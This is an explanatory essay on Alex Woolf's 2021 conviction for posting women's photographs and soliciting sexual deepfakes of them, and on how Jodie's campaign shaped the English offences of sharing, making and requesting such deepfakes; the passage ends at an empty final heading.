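# The "Jodie" deepfake case: Alex Woolf's 2021 conviction and the change in English law

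## What Woolf did and how Jodie identified him

Alex Woolf is a composer who studied music at Cambridge and won the BBC's Young Composer of the Year competition in 2012. On 16 August 2021, aged 26, he pleaded guilty at Thames Magistrates' Court in London over pictures of 15 women he knew. He had copied the pictures from social media and posted them online, asking strangers to turn them into pornography. English law then had no offence that fitted what he had done, so he was convicted of sending offensive messages and received a suspended prison sentence. One of the women was a close friend who now campaigns under the name Jodie. Her account later helped persuade Parliament to create new offences.

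### Making, requesting and sharing

A sexual deepfake is a fabricated image or video that appears to show a real person naked or in a sexual act. Its maker may use AI or other editing tools, often to fit a face from an ordinary photograph onto a body in existing pornography. Ladd, in *Understanding deepfaking*, traces the word to 2017, when a Reddit user posting as "deepfakes" put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. The Wisbech Standard, a Cambridgeshire newspaper, did not use the word when it covered Woolf's conviction in 2021, and wrote that he had asked people to "Photoshop" the women. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who has campaigned with Jodie, advises against the common phrase "deepfake porn". She prefers "sexually explicit deepfakes" and calls the practice deepfake sexual abuse.

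Different people may make a deepfake, request it from someone else, and share it by passing it on or publishing it. A man can make a deepfake at home and never show it to anyone, and McGlynn argues that this too does harm, because the mere possibility puts women in fear. He can also request one without any editing skill and without ever handling the finished file. On a forum of the kind Woolf used, someone who knows the woman supplies her photographs and people who have never met her edit them, possibly from abroad. Baroness Owen, who took up Jodie's case in the House of Lords, told Rodgers, in *The rise of AI 'porn'* (2024), that a single Reddit forum might have ten such people in ten countries. A law that banned only making deepfakes could miss the person who requested them.

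### The emails and the photograph

Jodie and Woolf became friends as teenagers through classical music. While she was still a teenager, someone began using her name and pictures on dating apps, and this went on for years. According to the BBC's *I was deepfaked by my best friend* (2024), a stranger who had arranged a date with "her" at Liverpool Street station wrote to her on Facebook in 2019. In May 2020 a friend told her about Twitter accounts that were posting pictures from her private social media, with captions implying that she was a sex worker. The accounts also had pictures of other women she knew from university and from Cambridge. Woolf denies any part in this earlier harassment, and his conviction does not cover it. The harassment explains why Jodie at first suspected the wrong man.

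Jodie began warning the other women, among them a close friend whom the BBC calls Daisy. Daisy asked the people running the accounts where the pictures came from. They answered that anonymous senders had submitted them, and one suggested that the sender was an ex. The two friends then listed every man who followed both of them on social media and could therefore see both sets of pictures. They crossed off the few they trusted completely, including relatives and Woolf, to whom Jodie had been turning for comfort about the dating profiles. That left Jodie's ex-boyfriend as the most likely suspect. She confronted and blocked him, and the posts stopped for some months, which must have strengthened the suspicion.

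In January 2021 Jodie received an anonymous email warning her that a man was posting her pictures on Reddit and giving a link. The sender used the name "HRobinisnotok", according to ATV Today's *Deepfake porn victim tells Radio 4 of “ultimate betrayal and humiliation”* (2024), a publicity piece for a BBC radio programme about the case. The link led to photographs of her and two friends, numbered one to three, under an invitation to say which of them readers would have sex with, marry or kill. Fifty-five people had commented. The photographs were recent and had gone up after Jodie blocked her ex-boyfriend, so she and Daisy realised they had accused the wrong person. Jodie later told Luis-Hobbs and Ronkin, in *‘The law is really slow in catching up’* (2024), that she had been about to start a new job and had tried to put the matter behind her.

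About six weeks later, in March, the same sender emailed a link to a pornographic site where someone had posted pictures of Jodie's face and asked other users to make fake pornography of her. According to Ladd, the poster wrote that he had "never done this before" and "would love to see her faked". He offered more photographs and details of her in exchange, and other users made the deepfakes. Jodie told Luis-Hobbs and Ronkin that there were probably about ten, a couple of them videos, though Ladd writes of dozens of images and videos. She knew the body was not hers, but thought that at a glance, late at night, it could have been. The poster had also published her location and other identifying information.

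Accounts differ on where the request appeared. The BBC's 2024 article places it on the pornographic site, while Rodgers and the BBC's *Composer Alex Woolf posted stolen pictures on porn sites* (2021) place it on Reddit. Woolf may well have asked in both places, since the prosecution concerned 15 women rather than a single thread.

Jodie searched the profile of the user who had made the request for clues to their identity. Most of the pictures came from her private Instagram account, so any of her approved followers could have copied them. But she also found one she had never posted, which showed her in profile with King's College, Cambridge, behind her. She remembered that Woolf had been standing beside her in the original, but someone had cropped him out. She had sent that photograph only to Woolf.

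The King's College picture was much better evidence than the list of followers. The list could only reduce the number of suspects, and the friends had ruled Woolf out before they started. The picture pointed specifically to Woolf's copy of the file. It did not prove that he had typed the posts himself, but his guilty pleas that August confirmed that he had.

Reports from the time of the conviction give a different account of the discovery. The BBC reported in 2021 that the March email stated that Woolf was behind the posts, while the Wisbech Standard wrote that the sender "suggested" it. Jodie does not mention this in her later accounts. In her petition, *Deepfake sexual abuse is not ‘porn’*, she writes that after the emails she had no idea who was responsible and looked over her shoulder at everyone. Perhaps she could not believe the email's accusation until she saw the photograph, but she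 has not described it that way.

### The police

Jodie and Daisy had phoned the police in 2020 about the Twitter accounts and were told that Twitter was responsible for removing the pictures. After the March email, Jodie went to the City of London Police, the small force that covers the capital's financial district. She spent three hours with its officers, who concluded that no crime had taken place. She then went to the Metropolitan Police, which covers the rest of London, and it took the case.

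Jodie had to do much of the investigating herself. With help from some of the other women, she assembled a 60-page document of photographs and emails, which meant revisiting the material that had distressed her. ATV Today reports that she gave this file to the Met. Ladd writes that Jodie also had it with her at the first police station. If that is right, the City of London officers' conclusion is harder to explain.

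Jodie told Luis-Hobbs and Ronkin that the two Met officers who first heard her account took her seriously, but that support then declined. She had no liaison officer and no telephone number to call for news. Her emails went unanswered for weeks, while she says Woolf was still posting. Officers eventually told her they had arrested "someone" but would not confirm that it was Woolf. Once they had confirmed it, they did not tell her what he had admitted or when he would appear in court. She found the hearing by ringing magistrates' courts in London and Cambridge. She told Rodgers that when she asked to read her victim impact statement aloud, the police replied that it would upset people attending for Woolf.

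Jodie had given the Met the names of the other women she recognised in the posts, but when the BBC began asking questions for its 2024 programme, it emerged that the force had never contacted some of them. The Met then contacted two women to apologise. A senior officer also apologised to Jodie and met her in person.

The City of London Police said it was sorry for any distress its response had caused and promised a review. It did not concede, then or in a further statement to Luis-Hobbs and Ronkin in December 2024, that its officers had misjudged whether there was a crime. The outcome suggests that they had, because Woolf pleaded guilty to 15 charges within months of the police turning Jodie away.

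The Met has defended its work while admitting it has not "always got it right". In a statement to Rodgers, it said its officers had continued despite independent legal advice that the case would be exceptionally difficult to prove, and had identified an offence that led to a successful prosecution. It also said most of the victims attended the hearing and could present personal statements. Jodie replied that only four victims read their statements. The Met can fairly take credit for the prosecution, which another force had declined to begin, but its defence does not address her main complaint, about how officers treated the women during the case.

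### What Woolf admits and what he denies

By pleading guilty, Woolf accepted responsibility for offensive messages about all 15 women. Prosecutors said that he knew all of them and that none of the original pictures was indecent. Several had met him while he was an undergraduate, according to a university statement in Varsity's *University condemns sexual offences committed by Alexander Woolf* (2021). In 2024 he told the BBC that he was sorry and "utterly ashamed" of the behaviour that led to his conviction, and that there were "no excuses" for it.

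Woolf denies impersonating Jodie on dating apps and says he had nothing to do with the harassment before the events in the charges. Some accounts do not separate what he was convicted of from what he denies. In a December 2024 Lords speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Owen described five years of thefts from Jodie's Instagram account and attributed the uploads to her best friend, but the conviction does not support so long a period.

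Woolf also denies writing the anonymous emails, and their sender remains unknown. At the meeting with the senior officer, police told Jodie that "HRobinisnotok" was Woolf, which would have meant that the friend who had comforted her had also directed her to the pictures. The Met later withdrew the claim, said it did not know who the sender was, and expressed regret for the mistake and its effect on her. The claim fitted poorly with the 2021 reports, because if Woolf had written the March email, he would have been naming himself.

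The reports also disagree about who put the finished deepfakes online. The BBC reported in 2021 that Woolf asked Reddit users to paste the women's faces onto the bodies of pornographic actresses, and then "posted these pictures on adult sites". The phrase most naturally means the edited pictures, though it could mean the clothed originals. Varsity, Cambridge's student newspaper, wrote that he uploaded "the edited pictures", but its account follows the BBC's so closely that it may not be separate evidence. The Wisbech Standard, which quoted the same prosecutor, reported that Woolf posted the downloaded originals on pornographic sites. It wrote that the edited pictures "were then posted on adult websites", but did not say who posted them.

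Later accounts emphasise his requests for others to make the deepfakes. Jodie told Luis-Hobbs and Ronkin that "a few different users" had posted them, and her petition says that users of the forum both created and published them. The BBC said in 2024 that Woolf had asked others to create deepfakes. Luis-Hobbs and Ronkin are inconsistent about his role. They introduce Jodie as a woman whose friend "created" the images, and they add "explicit deepfakes" in brackets to her statement that he was still posting during the investigation.

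There is no serious doubt that Woolf requested deepfakes. The evidence that he also published finished ones is mainly a sentence or two from August 2021, and there is almost no evidence that he made any himself. His position under the later law depends on which of these he did, because Parliament created separate offences for sharing, making and requesting deepfakes, starting with sharing. He shared a deepfake if he uploaded an edited picture of Jodie, whoever had made it, but only requested one if a stranger made and posted it for him. His guilty pleas do not establish which happened, because they were to sending offensive messages, which he did in either case.

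## Why he was convicted of sending offensive messages

Woolf admitted 15 charges under section 127(1) of the Communications Act 2003. This section makes it an offence to send, or cause someone else to send, a message or other matter over a public electronic communications network if it is "grossly offensive or of an indecent, obscene or menacing character". The wording goes back to a 1935 Act about telephone messages and contains nothing about sexual images or the consent of anyone shown in them.

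### The elements of section 127

The leading case on section 127, *DPP v Collins* (2006), was about telephone calls too. Between 2002 and 2004 a Leicestershire man repeatedly rang his MP's offices and ranted about immigration in racist language, speaking to staff or leaving recorded messages. Magistrates found his words offensive but not grossly offensive, and acquitted him. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that they should have convicted him.

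Lord Bingham, who gave the main judgment, said the test was whether a message was "liable to cause gross offence to those to whom it relates". Magistrates must judge this in context and by the standards of reasonable people in an open and just multiracial society. The people to whom the message relates need not receive it. The offence is complete when the message is sent, even if nobody hears it or the person who hears it does not mind. The prosecution must also prove that the sender intended the message to be grossly offensive to the people to whom it relates, or was aware that they might take it that way.

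This helped the case against Woolf, who was writing to strangers on sites where such posts were welcome. Lord Brown, another of the judges, had considered two racists who use abusive language to each other on the telephone. Neither takes offence, but in his view both commit the crime because they know the words insult the people they describe. By the same reasoning, Woolf could be guilty even if none of the 15 women saw a post and no reader objected. He had posted on public websites, so the network requirement posed no obvious difficulty either.

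Lord Bingham explained that Parliament aimed to stop people using a public service for messages that break society's basic standards. The women therefore matter under section 127 mainly because the court has to consider how offensive the message would be to them. The prosecution does not have to prove that they refused consent, that anyone made a sexual image of them or that they came to any harm. Consent might still matter as context, since a woman who had agreed to a post would be unlikely to find it grossly offensive. The maximum penalty is the same for posting a vile remark about a woman as for asking strangers to put her into pornography.

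Section 127 also does a poor job of separating abusive sexual images from consensual ones, because it covers indecent and obscene matter as well. Lord Brown noticed that this might criminalise people using telephone chat-lines, but left the question open. Read literally, the section would also cover much ordinary online pornography made by consenting adults.

Less than four weeks before Woolf was sentenced, the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reform to the government, published *Reforms to protect victims of online abuse and safeguard freedom of expression* (2021), which recommended a new communications offence for messages likely to cause serious distress. In February 2022 the government proposed scrapping section 127 but soon abandoned the plan, according to an essay published by the Bar Council, which represents barristers. Section 127(1) was still in force in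 August 2026.

### Captions and pictures

Jodie told Rodgers that the police regarded the sexually explicit captions, rather than the deepfakes, as criminal. Woolf had used degrading names for the women in the captions. Jodie found the language disgusting, but to her the crime was the abuse of her image. The police have not published their reasoning, but her account is consistent with a Wisbech Standard report that Woolf posted the pictures with "sexually explicit and derogatory comments".

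The law covered images as well as words. On 30 July 2021, 17 days before Woolf was sentenced, the High Court gave judgment in *DPP v Bussetti* (2021). A man had filmed partygoers burning an effigy of Grenfell Tower, the London block where a fire killed dozens of residents in 2017, and had sent the video to two WhatsApp groups. The Chief Magistrate acquitted him. The police had never recovered his video, and she could not be sure that it contained the offensive remarks heard on another video of the same party. Lord Justice Bean held that a court could convict on the pictures alone, even without sound. By that reasoning, a deepfake without a caption could itself be a grossly offensive message.

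The insults and requests for pornography made Woolf's posts offensive, since nobody would have found the original photographs he posted grossly offensive by themselves. A finished deepfake would have been more shocking evidence, but prosecutors would have had to prove that Woolf sent it or caused someone else to send it, and the reports conflict on who uploaded the edited pictures. A case based on the captions avoided that problem, which may be why the police concentrated on them. This is an inference, and the reported charges do not separate the words from the images.

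### The other charges available in 2021

Reports of the case do not give the prosecutors' reasons for choosing section 127, so the likely reasons have to come from the statutes.

Section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, usually known as the "revenge porn" offence, came closest to covering what Woolf did. It made it a crime to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of the person shown, intending to distress that person, and carried up to two years in prison in the Crown Court. But section 35 excluded any picture that was private or sexual only because someone had altered it or combined it with another. The government's explanatory notes give the example of a non-sexual photograph of a person merged with a sexual photograph of someone else, which is almost exactly what Woolf asked for. His original photographs did not qualify either, because they were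 not sexual.

The exclusion alone ruled out the charge, but proving intention would also have been difficult. Under section 33, a court may not conclude that a defendant intended distress just because it was the natural and probable result. Woolf posted anonymously and did not send the posts to Jodie, which suggests some other motive. In his 2024 statement to the BBC, he said he could not adequately explain why he had acted on his "impulses".

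In *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), the Law Commission confirmed that sharing a sexual deepfake was not covered, even if the sharer meant to cause distress. It had been working on the problem while Jodie was trying to get the police to act. On 26 February 2021, shortly before she received the second anonymous email, it opened a consultation with *Reforms to laws around intimate image abuse proposed to better protect victims* (2021), which included a proposal to outlaw sharing altered images such as deepfakes.

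The Malicious Communications Act 1988 covers grossly offensive and indecent messages and does not exclude altered images. Since 2015, the maximum sentence in the Crown Court has been two years in prison. However, one of the sender's purposes must be to cause distress or anxiety to the recipient or to someone else he intends the message to reach. Lord Brown pointed out in *Collins* that the two racists in his example, talking to each other on the telephone, would not be guilty under this Act. Woolf likewise expected his readers to enjoy the posts.

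The 1988 Act can apply to public posts. In *R v Joseph Barton* (2025), Liverpool Crown Court sentenced a former footballer for six offences under the Act, after a jury convicted him over posts on X, where he had more than 2.8 million followers. The jury had to be sure that Barton's purposes included causing distress or anxiety. Prosecutors would have needed evidence that Woolf meant the women to find his posts and be upset by them. He published Jodie's location and other details, which made her more likely to hear about the posts, but this is weak evidence that he wanted her to.

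Harassment looks like the most arguable alternative charge. The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 prohibits a course of conduct, normally on at least two occasions, that amounts to harassment and that the defendant knows or ought to know is harassment. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that Woolf wanted to cause distress. The posts about Jodie on Reddit and on the pornographic site could have counted as separate occasions. But Jodie told Rodgers that the police "didn't deem this to be harassment".

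Prosecutors may have hesitated to charge harassment because Woolf did not send the posts to Jodie, and because there may have been only one post about some of the other women. The Law Commission listed harassment among the general offences that prosecutors sometimes used for intimate images "where specific facts permit", but it is unclear whether the facts of this case did. The basic harassment offence had the same six-month maximum as section 127, so it would not have allowed a longer sentence, but it would have required the court to consider what Woolf had done to each woman.

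The choice of offence also affected how the authorities treated the victims. The Law Commission noted that victims of voyeurism and upskirting had automatic anonymity, while victims of other image offences did not. Jodie suspects she would have received more support if the police had considered the crime sexually motivated. Varsity reported that Woolf had been convicted of "sexual offences", although the law did not class his offences as sexual.

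### The sentence

Thames Magistrates' Court sentenced Woolf on the day he pleaded guilty. Varsity and the university dated the end of the case to 18 August, but the Wisbech Standard gave the date as 16 August, which fits the BBC's report that the hearing was on a Monday. The court imposed 20 weeks' imprisonment, suspended for two years. It also ordered 40 days of rehabilitation activity, 40 sessions of an accredited programme for sexual offending, and unpaid work. The BBC reported 180 hours of unpaid work and the Wisbech Standard reported 150, both within the 40 to 300 hours that courts could order.

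Woolf had to pay each woman £100, a total of £1,500, along with £85 in costs and a £128 victim surcharge. The court ordered him to delete the women's pictures from his devices and made an indefinite restraining order banning him from contacting them. A court can make such an order after a conviction for any offence, so it does not mean the court found that Woolf had harassed them.

An offence under section 127 is a summary offence, which means that only a magistrates' court can try it, and the maximum sentence is six months in prison, or about 26 weeks. Section 133 of the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 also limited consecutive terms for summary offences to six months in total, so the court could not impose a longer prison term for 15 offences against 15 women than for one.

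The court also had to take account of the guilty pleas. Under the Sentencing Council's guideline, a defendant who pleads guilty at the first opportunity normally receives a third off the sentence, and the reduction falls to a tenth by the first day of a trial. A third off the six-month maximum for a single charge leaves four months. With several summary offences, a court can reduce each term and then add them together, up to a total of six months. If the total reaches that limit, the guideline suggests only a modest further reduction for the pleas. If Woolf received full credit, the court could therefore impose at most a little over 17 weeks on one charge and no more than 26 weeks in total. The reports do not show how the court arrived at 20 weeks.

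The six-month limit explains why the term was short, but the court could still have made Woolf serve the 20 weeks immediately. The reports do not give its reasons for suspending the sentence. Two years was the longest suspension the law then allowed. The limit on prison terms did not determine the £100 payments either. Magistrates had no fixed cap on compensation from adult offenders, although they had to consider what the offender could afford. In a similar case in 2026, a man was jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored pictures of women he knew, as the barristers' chambers 2KBW reported in *Defendant jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored intimate images of women* (2026).

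### The prosecutor's view and Jodie's

Varinder Hayre, the district crown prosecutor, called Woolf's behaviour "severely depraved" and said the prosecution made clear that such conduct would not be tolerated. According to the Wisbech Standard, Hayre was especially pleased that Woolf had to delete the pictures and could not contact the women again.

Jodie told Rodgers that her £100 had paid for one therapy session. She also had a restraining order against her best friend, and she said the outcome did not feel like justice. The deletion order reportedly applied only to Woolf's devices, and she expects pornographic images of her to stay on the internet forever. In a briefing that May, McGlynn and Rackley (2021) had called for new powers for criminal and civil courts to order that such images be deleted and removed.

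Hayre's office had obtained convictions on all 15 charges under a law that Parliament had not written for such cases, and no clearly available charge would have allowed a much longer sentence. But the message to other men was less clear than Hayre suggested. Hayre spoke of prosecuting "sexual exploitation", but the offence Woolf admitted was sending offensive messages. Section 127 would not have applied to a man who made a deepfake of a friend and kept it to himself, because he would not have sent anything.

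## How the BBC programme and the campaign changed the law

Parliament created the sharing offence in October 2023, when it passed the Online Safety Act. Jodie did not tell her story in public until 2 April 2024, in the BBC radio programme *Degraded by Deepfakes*. The offence came from proposals the Law Commission published in July 2022, after a consultation that drew 354 written responses. The consultation closed in May 2021, about two months after Jodie found the request for deepfakes of her. She could have responded privately, but neither the BBC nor her petition mentions a response.

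### The programme and the gap it exposed

Kate West reported the programme for File on 4, an investigative series on BBC Radio 4. By then the Online Safety Act had made it a crime to share a sexual deepfake without consent, but not to make one or ask someone else to make one. Welsh wrote in *The Journal of Criminal Law* that the Act's framework was improved but not comprehensive. Jodie told the BBC she was angry that the new law did not cover people who, like Woolf, request deepfakes.

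Journalists had described such requests before. The BBC's *Deepfaked*, an article about an earlier documentary, reported that people asked for videos of their wives, neighbours, co-workers, mothers and daughters. Makers replied with instructions and prices. Jodie's account added a case in which the victim had identified the requester and a court had convicted him, but the reformed law still did not cover his request. McGlynn, who took part in the programme, used it that month to argue that making deepfakes should be an offence.

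On 16 April 2024, two weeks after the broadcast, the Conservative government announced such an offence. According to the UK Government's *Government cracks down on 'deepfakes' creation* (2024), makers would face a criminal record and an unlimited fine. The Independent reported that the offence would apply whether or not the maker intended to share the image. Ministers planned to add it to the Criminal Justice Bill, but that bill fell when the prime minister called a general election the following month. The announcement may still have had some effect. McGlynn reports that the largest deepfake website blocked British users after the announcement, as did a "nudify" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude.

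### Should it be a crime to make a deepfake and keep it?

In 2022 the Law Commission had considered and rejected an offence of making intimate deepfakes. Consultees had told it that making them might be common and could cause harm similar to that of other intimate image abuse. But on the evidence it heard, most of the harm came from sharing the images or threatening to share them, and it proposed to criminalise both. *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022) describes the fuller reasoning. The Commission accepted that making a deepfake violates the subject's sexual autonomy, but it thought that a woman who never learns of the image suffers little or no harm, so convicting the maker would restrict his freedom of expression too much.

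The law on voyeurism is difficult to reconcile with this view. A man who secretly films a woman undressing for his sexual gratification commits a crime even if he shows nobody and she never finds out. The Commission answered that taking a real picture invades privacy more tangibly. McGlynn, who calls making deepfakes "the new voyeurism", replies that the images feel real to victims and that the maker no longer needs to be near the woman. A secret film does expose a woman's actual body, which a deepfake does not, but that difference concerns her privacy and doesn't address the violation of her autonomy.

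Allen also accuses the Commission of inconsistency. The Commission recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove harm in intimate image cases. This suggests to Allen that the act itself is the wrong, in which case making an intimate image should count too. This objection is weaker, because Parliament can ban conduct on the grounds that it usually does serious harm without requiring prosecutors to prove harm in every case. The Commission doubted that making an intimate image usually does serious harm.

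McGlynn rejects the objection that a private deepfake is only a sexual fantasy, because a deepfake is a file that its maker can send to anyone at any moment, or lose control of through hacking or by accident. Under the Law Commission's proposals, the maker would have been punished once he shared it, but by then the victim may find it nearly impossible to remove every copy.

Baroness Gohir gave the Lords a more direct example, from a helpline run by the Muslim Women's Network. Some callers' partners controlled them by letting them know that intimate images existed, real or fake, without sharing them or threatening to. The Commission's proposals would have covered a man who showed a woman the image, which the Commission counted as sharing, or who threatened even implicitly to share it, but they might not have covered a man who only told her he had it.

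The two sides also disagreed about free expression. McGlynn argues that deepfakes restrict women's speech, because women who fear them withdraw from public life and the internet. She cites a 2024 survey in which 91% of women said deepfakes threatened women's safety. The survey came from Glamour, a magazine that campaigned with her, and it measured how worried women were rather than how many had changed their behaviour.

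Several peers said technology had overtaken the Law Commission's view. This is only partly fair, since the Commission knew in 2022 that one site for digitally undressing women in photographs had received 38 million hits in eight months. The ease of making deepfakes may matter more. Rodgers cites a 2023 study that found anyone with one clear photograph of a face could make a one-minute pornographic video in under 25 minutes, for free. When so many people can make a deepfake, it is harder to treat unshared ones as a rare private matter.

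McGlynn's argument is stronger where women know about the images or live in fear of them. For a woman who never finds out, the case for a crime depends mainly on her autonomy and on the risk that the file will leak. Jodie's experience could not settle the question, because forum users had published the deepfakes of her. It was much more relevant to whether requesting deepfakes should be a crime.

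### Baroness Owen's bill

Labour's election manifesto promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, but the new government left the ban out of its first King's Speech, which lists planned legislation. On 6 September 2024 Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, introduced her own bill to criminalise making or soliciting such deepfakes. McGlynn helped draft it.

Jodie publicly launched her campaign on 23 September with McGlynn, Glamour UK, the survivor group #NotYourPorn and the End Violence Against Women Coalition, an alliance of women's organisations. The campaign demanded stronger criminal law, better civil remedies, education in schools, money for specialist support, and a commission to hold technology companies to account (End Violence Against Women Coalition, 2024).

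The Lords debated the bill on 13 December. Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL]* (2024) reproduces the debate, in which Owen said that the solicitation offence was "inspired by my work with Jodie". She had introduced Jodie to many of the peers at a briefing the week before. She repeated her warning that, without the offence, a man could ask someone abroad to make the images, and she asked the government for a firm commitment that day, "for Jodie's sake".

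Lord Ponsonby, the justice minister, did not give one. He said English law already makes it a crime to encourage or assist almost any other crime, so once making deepfakes was illegal, asking someone in this country to make one would be too. Lord Banner asked what would happen if the maker lived somewhere that allowed it. Ponsonby said the question was so complex that he could not elaborate. The lack of an answer was a serious weakness in the government's position on forum requests like Woolf's.

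Every other speaker supported the bill. Ponsonby said he found it difficult to disagree with any of their points, but that the government would pass its own law later in the parliamentary session. Owen said she was "devastated". The Revenge Porn Helpline's *If Not Now, When?* (2024) criticised ministers for committing only to an offence of making deepfakes and for not ruling out a motive test. Lord Knight, a Labour peer, had suggested that it would be quicker to add the offences to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already before the Lords. The government did so within two months.

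### Motive or consent

On 7 January 2025, as SCL's *UK government cracks down on explicit deepfakes* (2025) reported, the government announced that it would create an offence of making explicit deepfakes. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* contains the clause that ministers drafted. The clause would have required prosecutors to prove that the woman did not consent and that the maker either intended to cause her alarm, distress or humiliation or acted for his own or someone else's sexual gratification. Owen and the campaign wanted the offence to depend on consent alone.

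The government's clause was broader than some of the criticism suggested. It would have covered a man who made deepfakes purely for money, if they were meant for his customers' sexual gratification. Woolf's posts showed a fairly obvious sexual purpose, so a similar test for requesting deepfakes would probably have covered him too. The clause was more likely to miss someone who made a deepfake as a joke or on a dare, or whose reasons nobody could establish.

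On this point the campaign could rely on the Law Commission, which had recommended in 2022 that taking or sharing an intimate image without consent should be an offence whatever the motive. People did these things for a laugh, money, status or no clear reason, and the victim suffered regardless. If the law required proof of motive, someone could admit what he had done and still escape prosecution because nobody could prove why he did it. More than 300 consultees had supported an offence that did not require proof of motive. The Commission still thought motive affected how serious the crime was, and proposed longer maximum sentences for people who acted for sexual gratification or to cause distress.

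Supporters of a motive test worried about criminalising too many people, especially teenagers. McGlynn replied that police and prosecutors already have guidance that limits the use of criminal law against children. A Conservative minister had also argued that a consent-based law against cyberflashing, the sending of unwanted sexual images, might lead courts to examine a woman's sexual history. McGlynn answered that governments had invested in better rape investigations to prevent this, and that the sharing offence already depended on consent.

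McGlynn's most practical objection was that a motive test discourages the police from investigating, because they have one more thing to prove. Owen told the Lords that, according to the charity Refuge, only 4% of offenders in recorded cases of image-based abuse were charged. The figure is consistent with McGlynn's argument, but it does not show how many cases failed because of motive rather than for another reason, such as an anonymous suspect.

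Ministers gave way in late January. Ponsonby introduced the government's clause only to withdraw it, saying that the government had considered additional evidence and agreed that an offence based on consent was right. Some peers had called this approach "strict liability", which normally means that prosecutors need not prove anything about the defendant's state of mind. The offence Parliament passed is less strict, because the maker must act intentionally and must not reasonably believe that the person depicted consents.

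### From the Lords to the statute book

On 5 February 2025 the government did not oppose Owen's amendments adding solicitation to the bill. The House of Commons later replaced them with a separate offence of requesting a deepfake, which applies wherever the person asked is based and even if nobody makes the image. In *Victory for Consent-Based Deepfake Abuse Law*, McGlynn (2025) wrote that she and a colleague, Gemma Davies, had pressed the government to make the law cover makers abroad. Owen's own bill passed the Lords on 7 February without government support, but by then ministers had adopted its main proposals on deepfakes.

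The last dispute was over whether defendants should have a defence of reasonable excuse. The Lords had voted against this defence, and the Commons restored it. Ministers said that without it the making offence would probably breach the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights, for example if someone were prosecuted for making a satirical picture of a politician in underwear. They also wanted to protect technology companies that test whether their systems will produce illegal images. Owen replied that the companies could test with pictures of people who had consented. Lord Pannick, a leading barrister, advised her that courts could protect satire without a general defence.

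The Law Commission had rejected a making offence because of concerns about free expression, and the same concerns later became an argument for an exception. Owen accepted the defence in return for a binding duty on the government to review it after two years. The bill became law in June 2025.

### Grok and the start of the new offences

The new offences could not take effect until a minister signed regulations to bring them into force, and by the end of 2025 no minister had done so. In January 2026 Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, said the criminal justice system had needed time to prepare. She said her colleague Alex Davies-Jones had signed the regulations the week before and the offences would take effect on 6 February.

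By then there was a scandal over Grok, the AI chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. Queen Mary University of London's *Deepfakes and consent* describes a trend in which users told Grok to put women in bikinis. Levitt did not mention Grok, but Jodie was certain that the scandal had forced the government to act. In a statement published by the End Violence Against Women Coalition (2026), she called the delay "deeply disappointing" and said it had caused avoidable harm. The timing supports her view, but does not prove that the regulations would otherwise have taken much longer.

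The coalition's figures for the scandal are less reliable. It says in one place that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images and in another that about 3 million women and children were victims, but the two counts are not equivalent because one person may appear in many images. The coalition also acknowledged that the new offences might not cover the kind of ordinary bikini picture that set off the scandal, because the legal definition of an intimate image refers to underwear and nudity.

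On the day the offences began, Jodie and other campaigners delivered her petition to Downing Street. It had about 73,000 signatures. Parliament had dealt with much of the first of the campaign's original five demands, on criminal law, but the End Violence Against Women Coalition still wanted:

- orders requiring websites and perpetrators to remove images within 48 hours;
- ways for victims to sue perpetrators and platforms;
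- a binding code of practice for technology companies, and an effective ban on nudify tools;
- a commission to help individual victims, which Ofcom, the media regulator, does not do;
- a wider definition of intimate images, to protect, for instance, a woman shown without her hijab.

It also asked for better education and for police to enforce the new law. Most of these demands reflect a problem that a conviction does not solve, since a victim may want her pictures removed quickly and not want to go through a criminal case.

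### How much the case changed the law

The people who worked with Jodie give her a great deal of credit. Elena Michael of #NotYourPorn said the law was "crafted from Jodie's experience", and McGlynn attributed the change to her "drive and commitment". SMK, a charity that supports campaigners, shortlisted her for an award, and its profile *Jodie Campaigns* says she helped secure the reform. All of them had reason to praise her, so their praise is weak evidence of what persuaded ministers. Ponsonby repeatedly thanked Owen for shaping the policy, though Owen thanked Jodie and another survivor, Sophie, before anyone else.

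An offence of making sexually explicit deepfakes would probably have come without Jodie. The Conservatives announced one two weeks after her programme, which left little time to develop a policy from scratch. The BBC's *Creating sexually explicit deepfakes to become a criminal offence* featured a different victim, the former *Love Island* contestant Cally Jane Beech. The Roscommon Herald's *'Haunting' to see deepfake pornography of myself, says journalist Cathy Newman* recounts that Newman had also watched a deepfake of herself for a Channel 4 investigation. Labour then put the ban in its manifesto, so it was committed to the change regardless of what Owen did.

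Labour had not promised to base the offence on consent, and its first draft used a motive test. Owen, McGlynn and the peers who supported them can claim much of the credit for the change to consent, helped by the Law Commission's earlier reasoning. Jodie's case was part of their campaign, but their argument did not depend on it.

The case had most influence on the offence of requesting a deepfake. In December 2024 the minister was still relying on the general law about encouraging crime, but within two months he had accepted that Parliament should deal with requests specifically. Owen had based that part of her bill on what happened to Jodie, and she used the case in the Lords to explain to ministers why a ban on making deepfakes would not be enough. Someone else might have found the same gap without Jodie's account.

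## What the law now makes of the same acts

If Woolf posted today what he posted in 2021, prosecutors could charge him with requesting deepfakes and perhaps with sharing them, though the new offences would still not cover everything he did. They cannot be used against the original posts because they do not apply to acts committed before they took effect. The sharing offence took effect on 31 January 2024, and the creation and requesting offences on 6 February 2026.

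### Posting clothed photographs with degrading captions

The photographs Woolf copied from social media were not intimate, so posting them would still not be a sexual offence. The sharing offence, section 66B of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, applies to a photograph or film that shows or appears to show someone in an "intimate state". Broadly, this means taking part in a sexual act, having exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, or using the toilet. Body parts covered only by underwear count as exposed. A picture of a dressed woman in front of a Cambridge college does not meet this definition, even with an obscene caption.

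For the Reddit post about Jodie and two friends, prosecutors would therefore have much the same choice as in 2021, between section 127 and harassment. The answer might differ on a forum where users make deepfakes, because under section 66F a request includes any act that "could reasonably be taken to be a request". Posting a woman's photograph there without comment might count as a request, though a court would have to decide how broadly to read the definition.

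### Asking strangers for deepfakes

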